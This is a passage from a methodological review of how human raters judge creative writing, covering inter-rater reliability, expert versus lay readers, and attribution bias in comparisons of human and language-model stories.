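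Even a panel's average score can be unreliable. *CLIN* reports intraclass correlations of 0.395 for originality and 0.489 for creativity when the scores of five raters of Persian literary texts are averaged. The equivalent values for a single rater are about 0.12 and 0.16. With agreement this low, it would take 18 raters to reach the conventional threshold of 0.70 for originality.

Researchers who use the consensual assessment technique usually apply the 0.70 threshold to the reliability of the panel's average score, which a large panel can reach with much less agreement between individual raters. Two raters need a single-rater reliability of 0.54 to reach it, while ten need only 0.19. A paper should therefore report both single-rater and panel reliability, or at least the number of raters. Adding raters does not reduce errors that they all share.

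Researchers can check a panel's reliability by splitting its ratings in half and comparing the halves. For *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, researchers randomly divided each text's labels into two halves and counted how often both halves put the text in the same category. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

### Similar works and pooled sources

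Agreement also depends on how much the works differ in quality. If each rater's error variance is 0.5 and the works' true scores have a variance of 1.0, the single-rater intraclass correlation is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5), or 0.67. If the same raters score works of nearly equal quality, with a true-score variance of 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, even though their error variance is unchanged.

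A low coefficient therefore doesn't prove that the raters are poor, and a high one may only mean that the works varied widely in quality. Baer and colleagues explained their own high coefficient this way.

This effect can be badly misleading in a study that compares sources. Suppose a researcher mixes equal numbers of machine stories, which average 5 out of 10, and professional stories, which average 7. Every rater can tell that the professional stories are better, but none can tell good stories from bad ones within either source. Each source's average is one point from the overall average of 6, so the difference between sources gives the pooled stories a variance of 1.0. With an error variance of 0.5, the intraclass correlation for the pooled stories is again 0.67, even though it is zero within each source.

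Yes/no answers have the same problem. In the 2023 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the average pass rate on the story tests was about 85% for stories from *The New Yorker* and 9% to 30% for the models' stories. If experts had answered a test at random, saying yes at each source's average rate, their Fleiss's kappa would have been about 0.34, without distinguishing between stories from the same source. The experts' actual average kappa was 0.41. The comparison is rough because pass rates varied from test to test, but it suggests that most of the agreement came from the gap between the professionals and the models.

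Pooled agreement is evidence that raters can tell the sources apart, which is enough for some studies. It isn't evidence that they can find a model's best story or measure how much a model's stories vary. Researchers should therefore report agreement within each source. They should also report the variances used to calculate it, because low agreement within a source can mean either that the raters were inconsistent or that the works were very similar.

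Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, reported agreement separately for human and machine texts. After meeting to align their standards, two annotators scored 100 short texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5 on the same five topics. The intraclass correlation for originality was 0.67 on the human texts and 0.70 on the machine texts, and for elaboration it was 0.69 on both. For fluency it was 0.42 on the human texts and 0.78 on the machine texts, and for flexibility it was 0.45 and 0.76. The researchers describe agreement on the machine texts as slightly higher, which understates the gap for fluency and flexibility. A pooled figure would have hidden this gap. The lower coefficients could mean that the annotators were less consistent on the human texts or that those texts were more alike in fluency and flexibility.

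### Agreement found in practice

*A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023), an early comparison of many models, found fairly good agreement between raters. The study used 65 stories about a fight between the hero of a comic novel and a pterodactyl. Twelve language models and a group of creative-writing students supplied five each. Ten other creative-writing students, all experienced at assessing such work, scored the stories out of ten on ten criteria. Each rater received one story from every source, so harsher raters could not put any one source at a disadvantage.

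Two raters scored each story. Their linearly weighted kappa was 0.48, and their total scores correlated at 0.58. The researchers considered this reasonable for such a subjective task. But the sources' average totals ranged from 32 to 80 out of 100, because some of the models could barely write a story. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, these differences between sources would have produced a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.45 even if the raters could not tell better stories from worse ones within any source. The correlation for stories from the same source was probably well below 0.58.

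*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) is an even clearer case of pooling. Sixteen members of a reading club used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer questions about six very short Spanish stories, three from ChatGPT-3.5 and three from a smaller model based on GPT-2. The readers' intraclass correlation was 0.97 on whether a story was credible. The ChatGPT stories averaged between 4.0 and 4.3 on this question and the others between 1.7 and 2.2, so nearly all of the agreement was about which model's stories were more credible. All six stories averaged between 2.1 and 2.7 on whether they offered a new vision of their genre, and the coefficient was −0.44. A negative coefficient means that the stories' averages differ less than expected from error alone, which in practice means no measurable agreement.

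In the same study, five literary scholars answered the questions about six stories by human authors. Their intraclass correlation was 0.87 on whether a story allowed interpretations beyond the literal one and −0.72 on whether they would give it as a present. The second question depends much more on the scholar's own taste and friends than the first, which is about the text.

The researchers also report that the scholars' answers were least consistent for the least experienced author. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It rises when the scores on a set of items rise and fall together. If the items are raters, it gives the consistency of the panel's average, but here the items were the ten questions about a single story. A high value therefore means that a scholar who scored a story high on one question tended to score it high on the others,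 whether or not the scholars agreed about the story.

The values were 0.80 and 0.79 for two stories by a well-known author, and 0.13 for one by a beginner. The pattern in between is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about who wrote two of the stories. In its discussion, a story with 0.34 is by the beginner and one with 0.75 is by a more experienced writer, but its table of authors has them the other way round. The values would be unstable anyway with only five scholars per story, so they are weak evidence at best of a link between agreement and the writer's experience.

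Agreement can be very low even when all the raters use the same written criteria. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), three volunteers scored 100 stories from 1 to 5. Six language models had written the stories, 50 from complete instructions and 50 from instructions given one at a time.

| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | Pairs of scores that matched exactly | Average gap in points |
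|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 0.232 | 39% | 0.84 |
| Genre effectiveness | 0.213 | 33% | 0.93 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.201 | 34% | 0.93 |
| Characterisation | 0.077 | 31% | 1.06 |
| Originality | 0.036 | 30% | 1.05 |

The three raters agreed on originality hardly more than chance would predict. But their average originality scores correlated at 0.44 with scores from AI judges, which would be unlikely if the ratings were pure noise. Part of the low agreement may come from some raters scoring more harshly than others, which lowers alpha but does not change which stories have the highest averages.

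The study also found that stories written from complete instructions scored higher for structure, averaging 3.51 against 2.99 for the other set, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.31 to 0.74. Each average combined 150 ratings, so much of the disagreement about individual stories cancelled out. Low agreement makes it hard to say which story is better, but a study can still find that one group of stories is better on average.

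Spangher and colleagues gathered agreement figures for a much wider range of work. An AI agent searched for published studies, and a second pass checked every figure against the original paper. The search found results for 716 qualities. Agreement was low (below 0.40) for 51% of them, moderate for 44% and high (0.80 or more) for 5%. These shares are rough because many of the studies measured something only loosely related to the quality in question. The 14 story tests of Chakrabarty and colleagues account for 131 of the 366 low results.

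People agree well about whether something is present, but much less about how good it is. In a 2020 study by van der Wal and colleagues, trained coders who marked absurd humour in television scenes had an alpha of 0.82. In a 2026 study by Amir and colleagues, three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes had a kappa of 0.19.

Some apparent differences in agreement disappear when the figures compared all describe a single rater. In a 2008 study by Kaufman and colleagues, ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems with a reliability of 0.83, but that figure describes the average of all ten poets' ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single poet's reliability was about 0.33. This is close to the average intraclass correlation of 0.34 between reviewers of journal manuscripts, reported in a 2010 review of 48 studies by Bornmann and colleagues.

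### Error or taste

Two experts may disagree because one was tired, or because one loves experimental fiction and the other cannot stand it. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* cites Amidei and colleagues, who argued that low agreement need not mean unreliable data, since people interpret language differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) says that disagreement on subjective tasks can carry information, but that some of it still comes from mistakes, lapses of attention and unclear instructions. Both are surely right, so researchers need to know how much disagreement comes from differences in judgment and how much from error, which they cannot learn from a coefficient based on a single round of ratings.

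Asking the same people to rate the same works again can. Leaving severity aside, the variance in a rater's scores has three parts. One is the quality that all raters see in the works, another is the rater's own lasting taste, and the rest is error that changes from one occasion to the next. Two different raters share only the first part, while a rater's first and second scores share both quality and taste:

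correlation between two raters = shared quality / total variance

correlation between a rater's first and second scores = (shared quality + taste) / total variance

Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.30 with each other, and each expert's at 0.80 with their own earlier scores. Shared quality then makes up 30% of the variance, taste 50% and error 20%, so most of the disagreement comes from taste rather than error. If the correlation between the experts were still 0.30 but each expert's correlation with their own earlier scores were only 0.35, taste would make up 5% of the variance and error 65%.

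Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves when they rate the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported this. A study can get a rough idea of self-agreement by repeating just a few items. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), for example, gave its annotators five questions twice.

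The available results come mostly from tasks other than judging creative quality. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. They later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order, after a delay long enough to make their first answers harder to remember. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Their ratings were fairly consistent, but judging whether two texts are similar is probably easier than judging whether either is original.

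In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts twice for how subjective they were. Each annotator's first and second scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42, respectively. The two annotators barely agreed with each other in the first round, but their scores correlated at 0.68 in the second. They had probably come to understand the task more similarly, since lasting differences in taste would have kept their scores apart in the second round too. The calculation above assumes that raters use the same standard both times, and here they apparently did not. Rescoring creative work adds another difficulty, because a plot twist may seem less original to a rater who already knows it is coming.

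If most of the disagreement is error, a researcher can reduce it with clearer instructions, shorter sessions or second ratings from the same experts. If it comes from differences in taste, the researcher needs more experts and has to decide whose tastes the average should represent. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), participants reported their personal threshold for making a judgment, and their intraclass correlation was close to zero. The researchers expected this because there was no correct answer to converge on, and argued that what mattered was whether the group's average was stable. The same reasoning applies to ratings of stories if the aim is to learn what a group of experts likes on average, but not if the aim is to call one particular story the best.

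## How expert and lay raters differ

Expert raters are scarce and expensive, while students and paid online participants are easy to find. If both groups scored works in much the same way, researchers could recruit lay raters instead. Psychologists tested this on poems and short stories, and the results for the two were rather different.

### Poems and short stories

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked 205 university students to spend about ten minutes writing a science-fiction poem modelled on the haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then scored the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The student raters took part for course credit and had no particular background in poetry.

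The poets' and students' average scores correlated at only 0.22, which means they shared under 5% of their variance. The poets were also more severe, with a mean of 3.09 against the students' 4.47. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this is because poets are used to reading better poems. The instructions may also have contributed to this difference. They asked raters to put roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which would give a mean of 3.5, so the students seem to have followed them less closely. The difference in severity can't explain the low correlation, since it needn't change the order of the poems.

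Random error explains little of it either. Individual students were inconsistent, and ten of them would have had a panel reliability of about 0.58, against 0.83 for the ten poets. But the average of the whole student group had a reliability of 0.94. To estimate how closely two panels would agree if neither made random errors, researchers use this formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of panel A × reliability of panel B)

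For the poems, this gives 0.22 / √(0.83 × 0.94), or about 0.25. The students as a group rated the poems' creativity consistently, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the poets' ratings.

Expert and lay raters agreed much more closely on short stories. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, used 203 stories that students had also written in ten minutes. The experts were ten published writers, eight of them with a master's degree in creative writing or a doctorate in English, and the lay raters were again 106 students. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.71, or 0.77 after the same correction, and their mean scores were close, at 4.50 for the writers and 4.79 for the students.

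That result depended on the large number of students. The combined ratings of all 106 students were as reliable as those of the ten writers (both about 0.92), but ten students would have had a reliability of only 0.53, and their expected correlation with the writers would have fallen to about 0.54.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that lay raters did better with stories because more people read fiction than poetry. That is plausible, but three-line poems may also be harder to judge. The experts agreed less about the poems too. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single expert is 0.55 for the stories and 0.33 for the poems.

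A correlation of 0.71 may be good enough for comparing groups of student stories, though not for judging individual ones. It is less reassuring for a study of machine writing, because all of these stories came from students. Two groups of raters can agree about student stories but disagree about machine stories if the machine stories have some quality that only one group likes.

### Quasi-experts and fields without credentials

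Many people know a field better than a novice does but have no recognised standing in it. Kaufman and Baer call them quasi-experts and give the example of a student on a master's course in art.

Quasi-experts often rate much as experts do, which is the case for using them. In one study, talented high-school writers scored 28 poems and 27 stories. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories with the combined ratings of professional writers, teachers and psychologists. Both figures fall within the range of correlations between those three groups, which ran from 0.67 to 0.90. In another study, 129 college students rated 680 films, and their ratings correlated at 0.43 with those of professional critics. Ratings from film websites open to the public, which attract many keen amateurs, correlated at 0.72 with the critics' ratings and 0.65 with the students'.

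People who know a neighbouring subject may not rate work as experts in the field do. When three groups scored collages by 22 girls, the artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' but only 0.44 with the psychologists'. More distinguished raters don't always agree with one another. In a study of children's musical compositions, the music teachers agreed with one another but the three composers did not, although three is a very small panel.

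Training might turn lay raters into passable substitutes for experts. Kaufman and Baer describe a 2005 experiment in which Dollinger and Shafran showed five people with a background in psychology some drawings along with experts' scores. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated with artists' scores at 0.87 for drawing quality and 0.90 for overall creativity. The experiment had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much the training helped. Such training also teaches raters to copy the experts' taste, including any mistakes in it.

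Some fields have no degrees or prizes by which to identify experts. Kaufman and Baer ask who would be the right expert on car commercials: advertisers, car makers, film-makers or people who might buy the car. For photo captions or T-shirt designs, they think raters without special expertise may be good enough, but they warn that ratings in such fields are more tentative because there is no recognised panel to check them against. They ask researchers to describe their raters' expertise or, if the raters are not experts, to cite any evidence that similar people give valid ratings in that field.

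Researchers use various substitutes for a credential to identify experts. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* took its experts from Contra, a network of independent professional creatives. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-made pictures, relied on respondents' descriptions of themselves. Those who called art their job or greatest passion and considered themselves experts correctly identified whether a person or an AI had made a picture 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for respondents with no familiarity with art. The self-descriptions were therefore somewhat informative, but identifying a picture's source is a different skill from judging how good it is.

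Raters' expertise also has to fit the works they judge. Kaufman and Baer would rather have poems by nine-year-olds judged by someone who knows children's writing than by a Pulitzer Prize poetry jury.

### Trained and general readers of literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, tested how expert and lay raters respond to machine writing. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. For each of 50 well-known authors, three of the writers each wrote an imitation of up to 450 words, producing 150 passages in total. They worked without a time limit from 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage.

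The researchers gave the same material to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and paired each human passage with one from a model. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except the passage it would have to imitate. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of that author, making 90 more pairs.

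The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though none judged their own passages. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online. Readers compared pairs of passages blind and answered one of two questions. For the first, they chose the better-written passage. For the second, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the one closer to the author's style. They explained each choice in two or three sentences. Three trained readers and 19 general readers (21 for the fine-tuned models) judged every pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgments, 1,440 of them from trained readers.

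The study reports its results as odds ratios, which here are the machine passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's. A passage's odds of winning are its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing. If the machine passage wins 70% of the time, its odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33, and the human passage's are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is then 2.33 / 0.43, or about 5.4. Readers favoured the machine if the ratio is above 1 and the human writers if it is below 1.

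Every win for one passage is a loss for the other, so these odds ratios are the square of the machine's odds of winning. The machine's winning share is therefore the square root of the ratio divided by one plus that square root. A ratio of 5.4 means that the machine won 70% of the time, not the 84% that odds of 5.4 to 1 would imply. A ratio of 0.13 has a square root of 0.36, and 0.36 / 1.36 is 27%. The paper describes this result as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but the trained readers chose the human passage less than three times as often as the machine's.

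| Models and question | Trained: odds ratio | Trained: chose machine | Trained: kappa | General: odds ratio | General: chose machine | General: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

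With prompting alone, the two groups disagreed about which source's writing was better. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.08), but they preferred the machine's writing more often than chance can explain. Any careless answers would have made this preference look weaker than it was.

The general readers also agreed somewhat on which machine passages were better than their rivals. If kappa is treated as a rough measure of one rater's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.62 for a panel of 19 general readers and 0.68 for a panel of three trained readers. The large group of general readers was therefore nearly as consistent as the small group of trained readers, though the two groups tended to have opposite preferences.

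Trained readers came to prefer the models' writing after fine-tuning. Their preference was modest for writing quality and much stronger for imitation of style. For quality, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.16 to 3.02) corresponds to the models winning about 52% to 63% of comparisons. General readers favoured the fine-tuned models by a wider margin on both quality and style.

The researchers attribute the reversal to the loss of features typical of machine writing, such as clichés. Trained readers, unlike general readers, had given lower scores to prompted passages that a detection program rated as more likely to be machine-written. But three measured features of style, including clichés, accounted for only about a quarter of that effect, so most of what the trained readers disliked remains unidentified. The two sets of pairs also differ in more than fine-tuning, since the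 second covers fewer authors and only one of the three models.

The writers also served as raters and came from similar programmes, so they may have favoured the sort of prose those programmes teach. Loyalty to human writers can't fully explain their choices, because they chose the fine-tuned machine's passages more often than not. Many were still working towards their degree, which would make them quasi-experts by Kaufman and Baer's example, though almost all had published in literary magazines.

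In March 2026, general readers showed a similar preference in a blind *New York Times* quiz. Of more than 86,000 participants, 54% preferred the AI-written passages. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the newspaper's readers, let alone of the public.

### What the two groups look for

In January 2026, two of the three researchers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon, examined the reasons behind these choices in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* They used the same 28 trained readers but only 131 general readers, and decided each pair by majority vote. With prompted models, trained readers preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of pairs, and general readers did in 44.0%. With fine-tuned models, trained readers preferred the machine passage in 62.2% of pairs, and general readers did in 68.9%.

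Majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is. If three readers each have a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two will choose it about 82% of the time. The smaller study found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, whereas the larger one did, probably because 90 majority votes from each group carry much less information than 2,160 individual judgments.

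General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or beautiful without explaining why. The trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of the sentences. Two of them independently complained that an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained things the scene had already made clear.

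One general reader objected to "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Disliking them is a reasonable and common preference when judging quality, but it would be a mistake to count them against the imitation when judging style.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had preferred the machine's passage. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Experts may therefore use lay criteria at times, particularly with short passages without context. But by then the writers knew a machine had written the passages, which may have changed how they remembered their reasons.

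The split was even sharper in an earlier experiment. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of about five sentences around three given words. On a five-point scale, experts gave the human stories a mean creativity score of 3.58 and the machine stories 2.33, while lay raters gave the human stories 2.45 and the machine stories 3.65. Lay raters' scores rose with the number of different words in a story, and experts' scores rose with how far its meaning was from that of other stories written around the same words.

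Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that complicated language looks creative to lay raters. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The machine stories were longer and more alike than the human ones, and the analysis did not separate the two sources. Any group that preferred machine stories, for whatever reason, would therefore have seemed to reward long stories that resembled one another.

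The two groups also read different amounts. The two "experts", psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, read all 431 stories, while the 96 lay raters read about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of a" appeared 20 times in the machine stories, and "in the heart of the" 33 times. Someone who reads the whole set will get tired of that repetition, but a lay rater may never notice it. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from how much they read rather than from their training.

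*The Reader is the Metric* compared the tastes of 101 raters across five collections totaling 1,471 stories. For each rater, the researchers trained a program to predict which of two stories the rater preferred, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. They grouped raters by the features that mattered most in the predictions. One group, mostly lay raters, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop, expressive style and shifts in emotion.

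This supports the idea that lay and expert raters want different things, but each collection had only one kind of rater. Critics and writers judged two collections, literature students judged one, and lay raters judged the other two. Differences between the stories could therefore be mistaken for differences between the raters. The Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon study is better evidence because lay and expert raters judged the same pairs.

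Similar differences appear in visual art. In a 1996 study of student art by Hekkert and van Wieringen, which Kaufman and Baer also discuss, scores from experts and interested non-experts were related for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality. The two groups also tended to agree about figurative art but not abstract art. How far lay raters can replace experts therefore depends on what they are asked to judge as well as on the field.

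### Whose judgment should count

Kaufman and Baer argue that experts' opinions should prevail when experts and non-experts disagree about creativity. They compare lay ratings to the scores people would give foreign films without knowing the language or having subtitles, which nobody would take as a measure of quality.

A lay rater judging a new theory in nuclear engineering is like a viewer watching a foreign film without subtitles, since most people can't follow such a theory at all. The comparison fits short fiction less well, because a general reader who finds a story dull has still understood the language.

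Experts notice things that others miss, such as a stock ending that seems fresh to someone who has read fewer stories. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) offers a related explanation of why machine writing appeals to people. Kitsch repeats familiar patterns to produce an easy emotional effect, and the paper reports that readers perceive language models' texts as kitschy. On this view, a popular preference can be real without showing that the work is creative.

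The main objection to relying on experts is that they may agree because they learned the same taste. Some of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said this about their own training. One said that MFA programmes push people to write in a very specific way and that students arrive having read the same books. Another compared the programmes' "homogenizing impulse" with that of AI. The trained readers' kappa of 0.67 may partly reflect this shared training.

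Researchers could test whether the preference reflects a single school's taste by recruiting experts from different traditions, such as literary novelists, editors of popular fiction and critics from another country. If they all preferred the same source, that explanation would be unlikely. The 28 trained readers don't provide that test, since all lived in the United States and nearly all came through the same kind of programme.

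*The Reader is the Metric* takes the opposite position to Kaufman and Baer. It treats differences between readers as meaningful and rejects the assumption that averaging a group's ratings reveals an objective literary quality. The evidence that lay preferences are systematic partly supports this view. But lay raters may systematically prefer something other than creativity, such as easy reading, in which case a researcher who asked them about creativity would have measured the wrong thing.

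Kaufman and colleagues argued in 2008 that the choice of rater should depend on the study's purpose. They pointed out that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales may learn more from ordinary filmgoers than from critics. By the same reasoning, general readers are the right judges of whether the public will enjoy machine-written fiction, and experts are better judges of whether it adds anything new to literature. Researchers who study both questions should report the answers separately.

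When expert and lay judgments are combined, the winner can depend on how many raters each group happens to have. In the comparison of writing quality with prompted models, three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair. The trained readers chose the machine's text 27% of the time, and the general readers chose it 57% of the time. The machine wins with 53% if every judgment counts equally, but loses with 42% if each group counts equally.

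## What raters have seen before and what they believe about the source

Two experts with the same training can still score a story differently. One may have read it before or been told that a machine wrote it, or may think its phrasing sounds like a chatbot's. An expert may also have just finished a much better story, or have helped build the model being tested. Each of these can change one source's scores more than another's.

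### Recognising a particular work

Researchers often take their human baseline from published work, which experts are the most likely to have read. An expert who recognises a *New Yorker* story knows that a person wrote it, so the rating is no longer blind. The expert may also remember what critics said about the story or have thought about it for years. Recognition will usually raise the human score, although a familiar twist no longer surprises.

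Recognizing a human work can also affect the machine's score. In an older study of machine-made music, listeners who knew the human song said they had marked down the generated piece paired with it. The study did not measure this effect, but the listeners' reports suggest that dropping famous human works from the averages may not be enough, because the scores of the works rated alongside them may also have changed.

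In another older music study, 74 of the 76 listeners who said they knew a certain human melody judged it to be human (97%). But of the 67 who said they knew one of the machine's melodies, 60 judged that melody to be human (90%). These answers measure what listeners believed about a melody's origin, not how good they thought it was.

The 67 listeners presumably had not heard the machine's melody before the study. They may have confused it with a similar tune, or the program may have reused part of a real one. Bauer (2016), in *A hybrid approach to supervised machine learning for algorithmic melody composition*, describes how such reuse happens in Markov models, which choose each note based on the notes just before it. A model that looks back over many notes but has little training data will output copies of its training melodies, or large fragments of them in a new order.

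Machine works that deliberately imitate a particular human work are a harder case, because knowing the original could raise or lower a rater's score. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Popular Music Generation Using Imitation and Structure*, built a system that writes a new pop song in the style of an existing one. They point out that an imitation too close to the original can sound like the original played with mistakes, which would lower ratings most among listeners who know the original. But they also found that people who liked the original more tended to like the imitation more. The same effects could occur with machine stories written from the plots of published ones.

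A simple remedy is to ask raters, after they score each work, whether they had met it before and what it is called. Asking for the title helps because, as the melody study suggests, people can feel sure they recognize something that is new to them. Researchers can then report the result with and without the affected ratings, including those of any work the rater compared directly with the familiar one.

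Leaving out ratings from experts who recognise a story can lower a baseline's average score, because the best-known stories are often the best ones. If three of five experts recognise the strongest story, and the researcher removes their scores for it and averages all the remaining ratings together, that story counts for less than half as much as one that nobody recognised. Averaging the scores for each story first, and then averaging across stories, gives every story equal weight.

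### Recognising a machine's style

A rater who has never seen creative work by a machine may still know the style. People who read a lot of text from language models notice habits such as stock phrases and neat morals at the end. A rater who recognizes these habits may give a lower score because they are tired of them, or because they conclude that a machine wrote the work.

Of these two influences, only the rater's belief about the source is clearly a bias. A story that opens with an image the rater has seen in forty other stories is less original to that rater, whoever wrote it. Experts are supposed to use this kind of experience under the consensual assessment technique. Either influence could explain why trained readers gave lower scores to detectable machine prose in the comparison of prompted models with creative-writing students and graduates.

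Experience with AI seems to help people spot machine prose more than experience with literature does. *Bot or not* (Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, *Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026) describes two experiments with 905 adults in total. Each participant read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in AI did better, while those who rated themselves as more expert in fiction did not. Accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

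Readers are better at telling human from machine writing in some other texts. In a public quiz by Lancaster University (2026), people judged whether hotel reviews came from humans or machines. By July 2026, their average accuracy was 64.8% over 7,066 attempts of 15 questions each. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they may have been more interested or more confident than most people. Still, results from readers of a few short stories are not enough to assume that raters cannot tell the sources apart.

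The error from style will usually lower the machine's scores, and it can grow as raters see more machine text. Expert scores from 2023 may therefore differ from those the same experts would give the same works today.

Human works may also benefit when raters resemble their makers. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, op 't Hof, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected stories from Chinese students, students in the Netherlands, ChatGPT-3.5 and the Chinese model Kimi. They selected four stories from each group and translated them so that all 16 were available in both Chinese and English. Then 120 new raters, 30 from each of the same four groups, scored the stories.

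The human raters found the human stories more original, and the AI raters found the AI stories more appropriate. The human raters showed no preference on appropriateness, and the AI raters showed none on originality. Both human and AI raters also found stories from their own culture more appropriate. With only four stories per kind of creator, one unusually good story could produce some of these differences. But the human and AI raters scored the same stories, so story quality alone cannot explain why their preferences differed.

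To reduce the effect of style, researchers can remove incidental signs such as headings, unusual punctuation and a uniform length. They can use several models and prompts, so that one model's habits do not identify every machine work, and give each rater only a few works from each model. Rewriting every work in one neutral style, as Hu and colleagues did with short ideas, hides more of the style, but it would make little sense for poems or stories, where the wording is much of what the expert is supposed to judge. Researchers can also ask raters how often they use language models, which takes very little effort, and check whether heavy users score machine works differently.

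### Being told the source

Attribution bias is a change in score caused by what the rater believes about the source. To measure it, researchers show the same work to different raters and randomly assign the source label each rater sees. A difference in the average scores therefore comes from the label.

The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that readers rated stories lower when they believed an AI had written them, whether or not that was true.

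The first experiment in *Bot or not* repeated the test on a larger scale. Sears and Weisberg recruited 1,682 adults, each of whom read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. They told some readers that a person had written their story and the rest that ChatGPT had, and this information was false for many readers. Readers then rated how good the story was and how absorbing they found it.

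Readers rated stories higher for quality and engagement when the stories were labelled as human-written. But the stories ChatGPT actually wrote scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written. Readers who viewed AI more favourably tended to give higher ratings to the stories labelled as AI-made.

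The experiment is much stronger evidence about labels than about sources. Readers saw every story under both labels, so a weak story lowered both averages. The comparison of sources used only three stories from each source. More readers would give a more precise average for those six stories, but replacing one of the human stories with a better one might have reversed the 6% gap. The label effect might also be larger or smaller for other kinds of fiction. Appel, Malecki and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which an AI label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but had less effect on science fiction.

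A larger set of experiments gives a better estimate of the average label effect. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Berg, Raj and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total. Disclosing that an AI had written a text lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried various ways of presenting the AI's role, but none reliably reduced the effect.

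An effect of this size could hide a real difference between sources. If machine stories deserve scores 6% higher than human ones, and honest labels lower the machine scores by 6.2%, the two sources will score almost the same (1.06 × 0.938 = 0.994). The two percentages come from different studies and may not apply to the same works, but they are close enough to show why a comparison with labels is hard to interpret.

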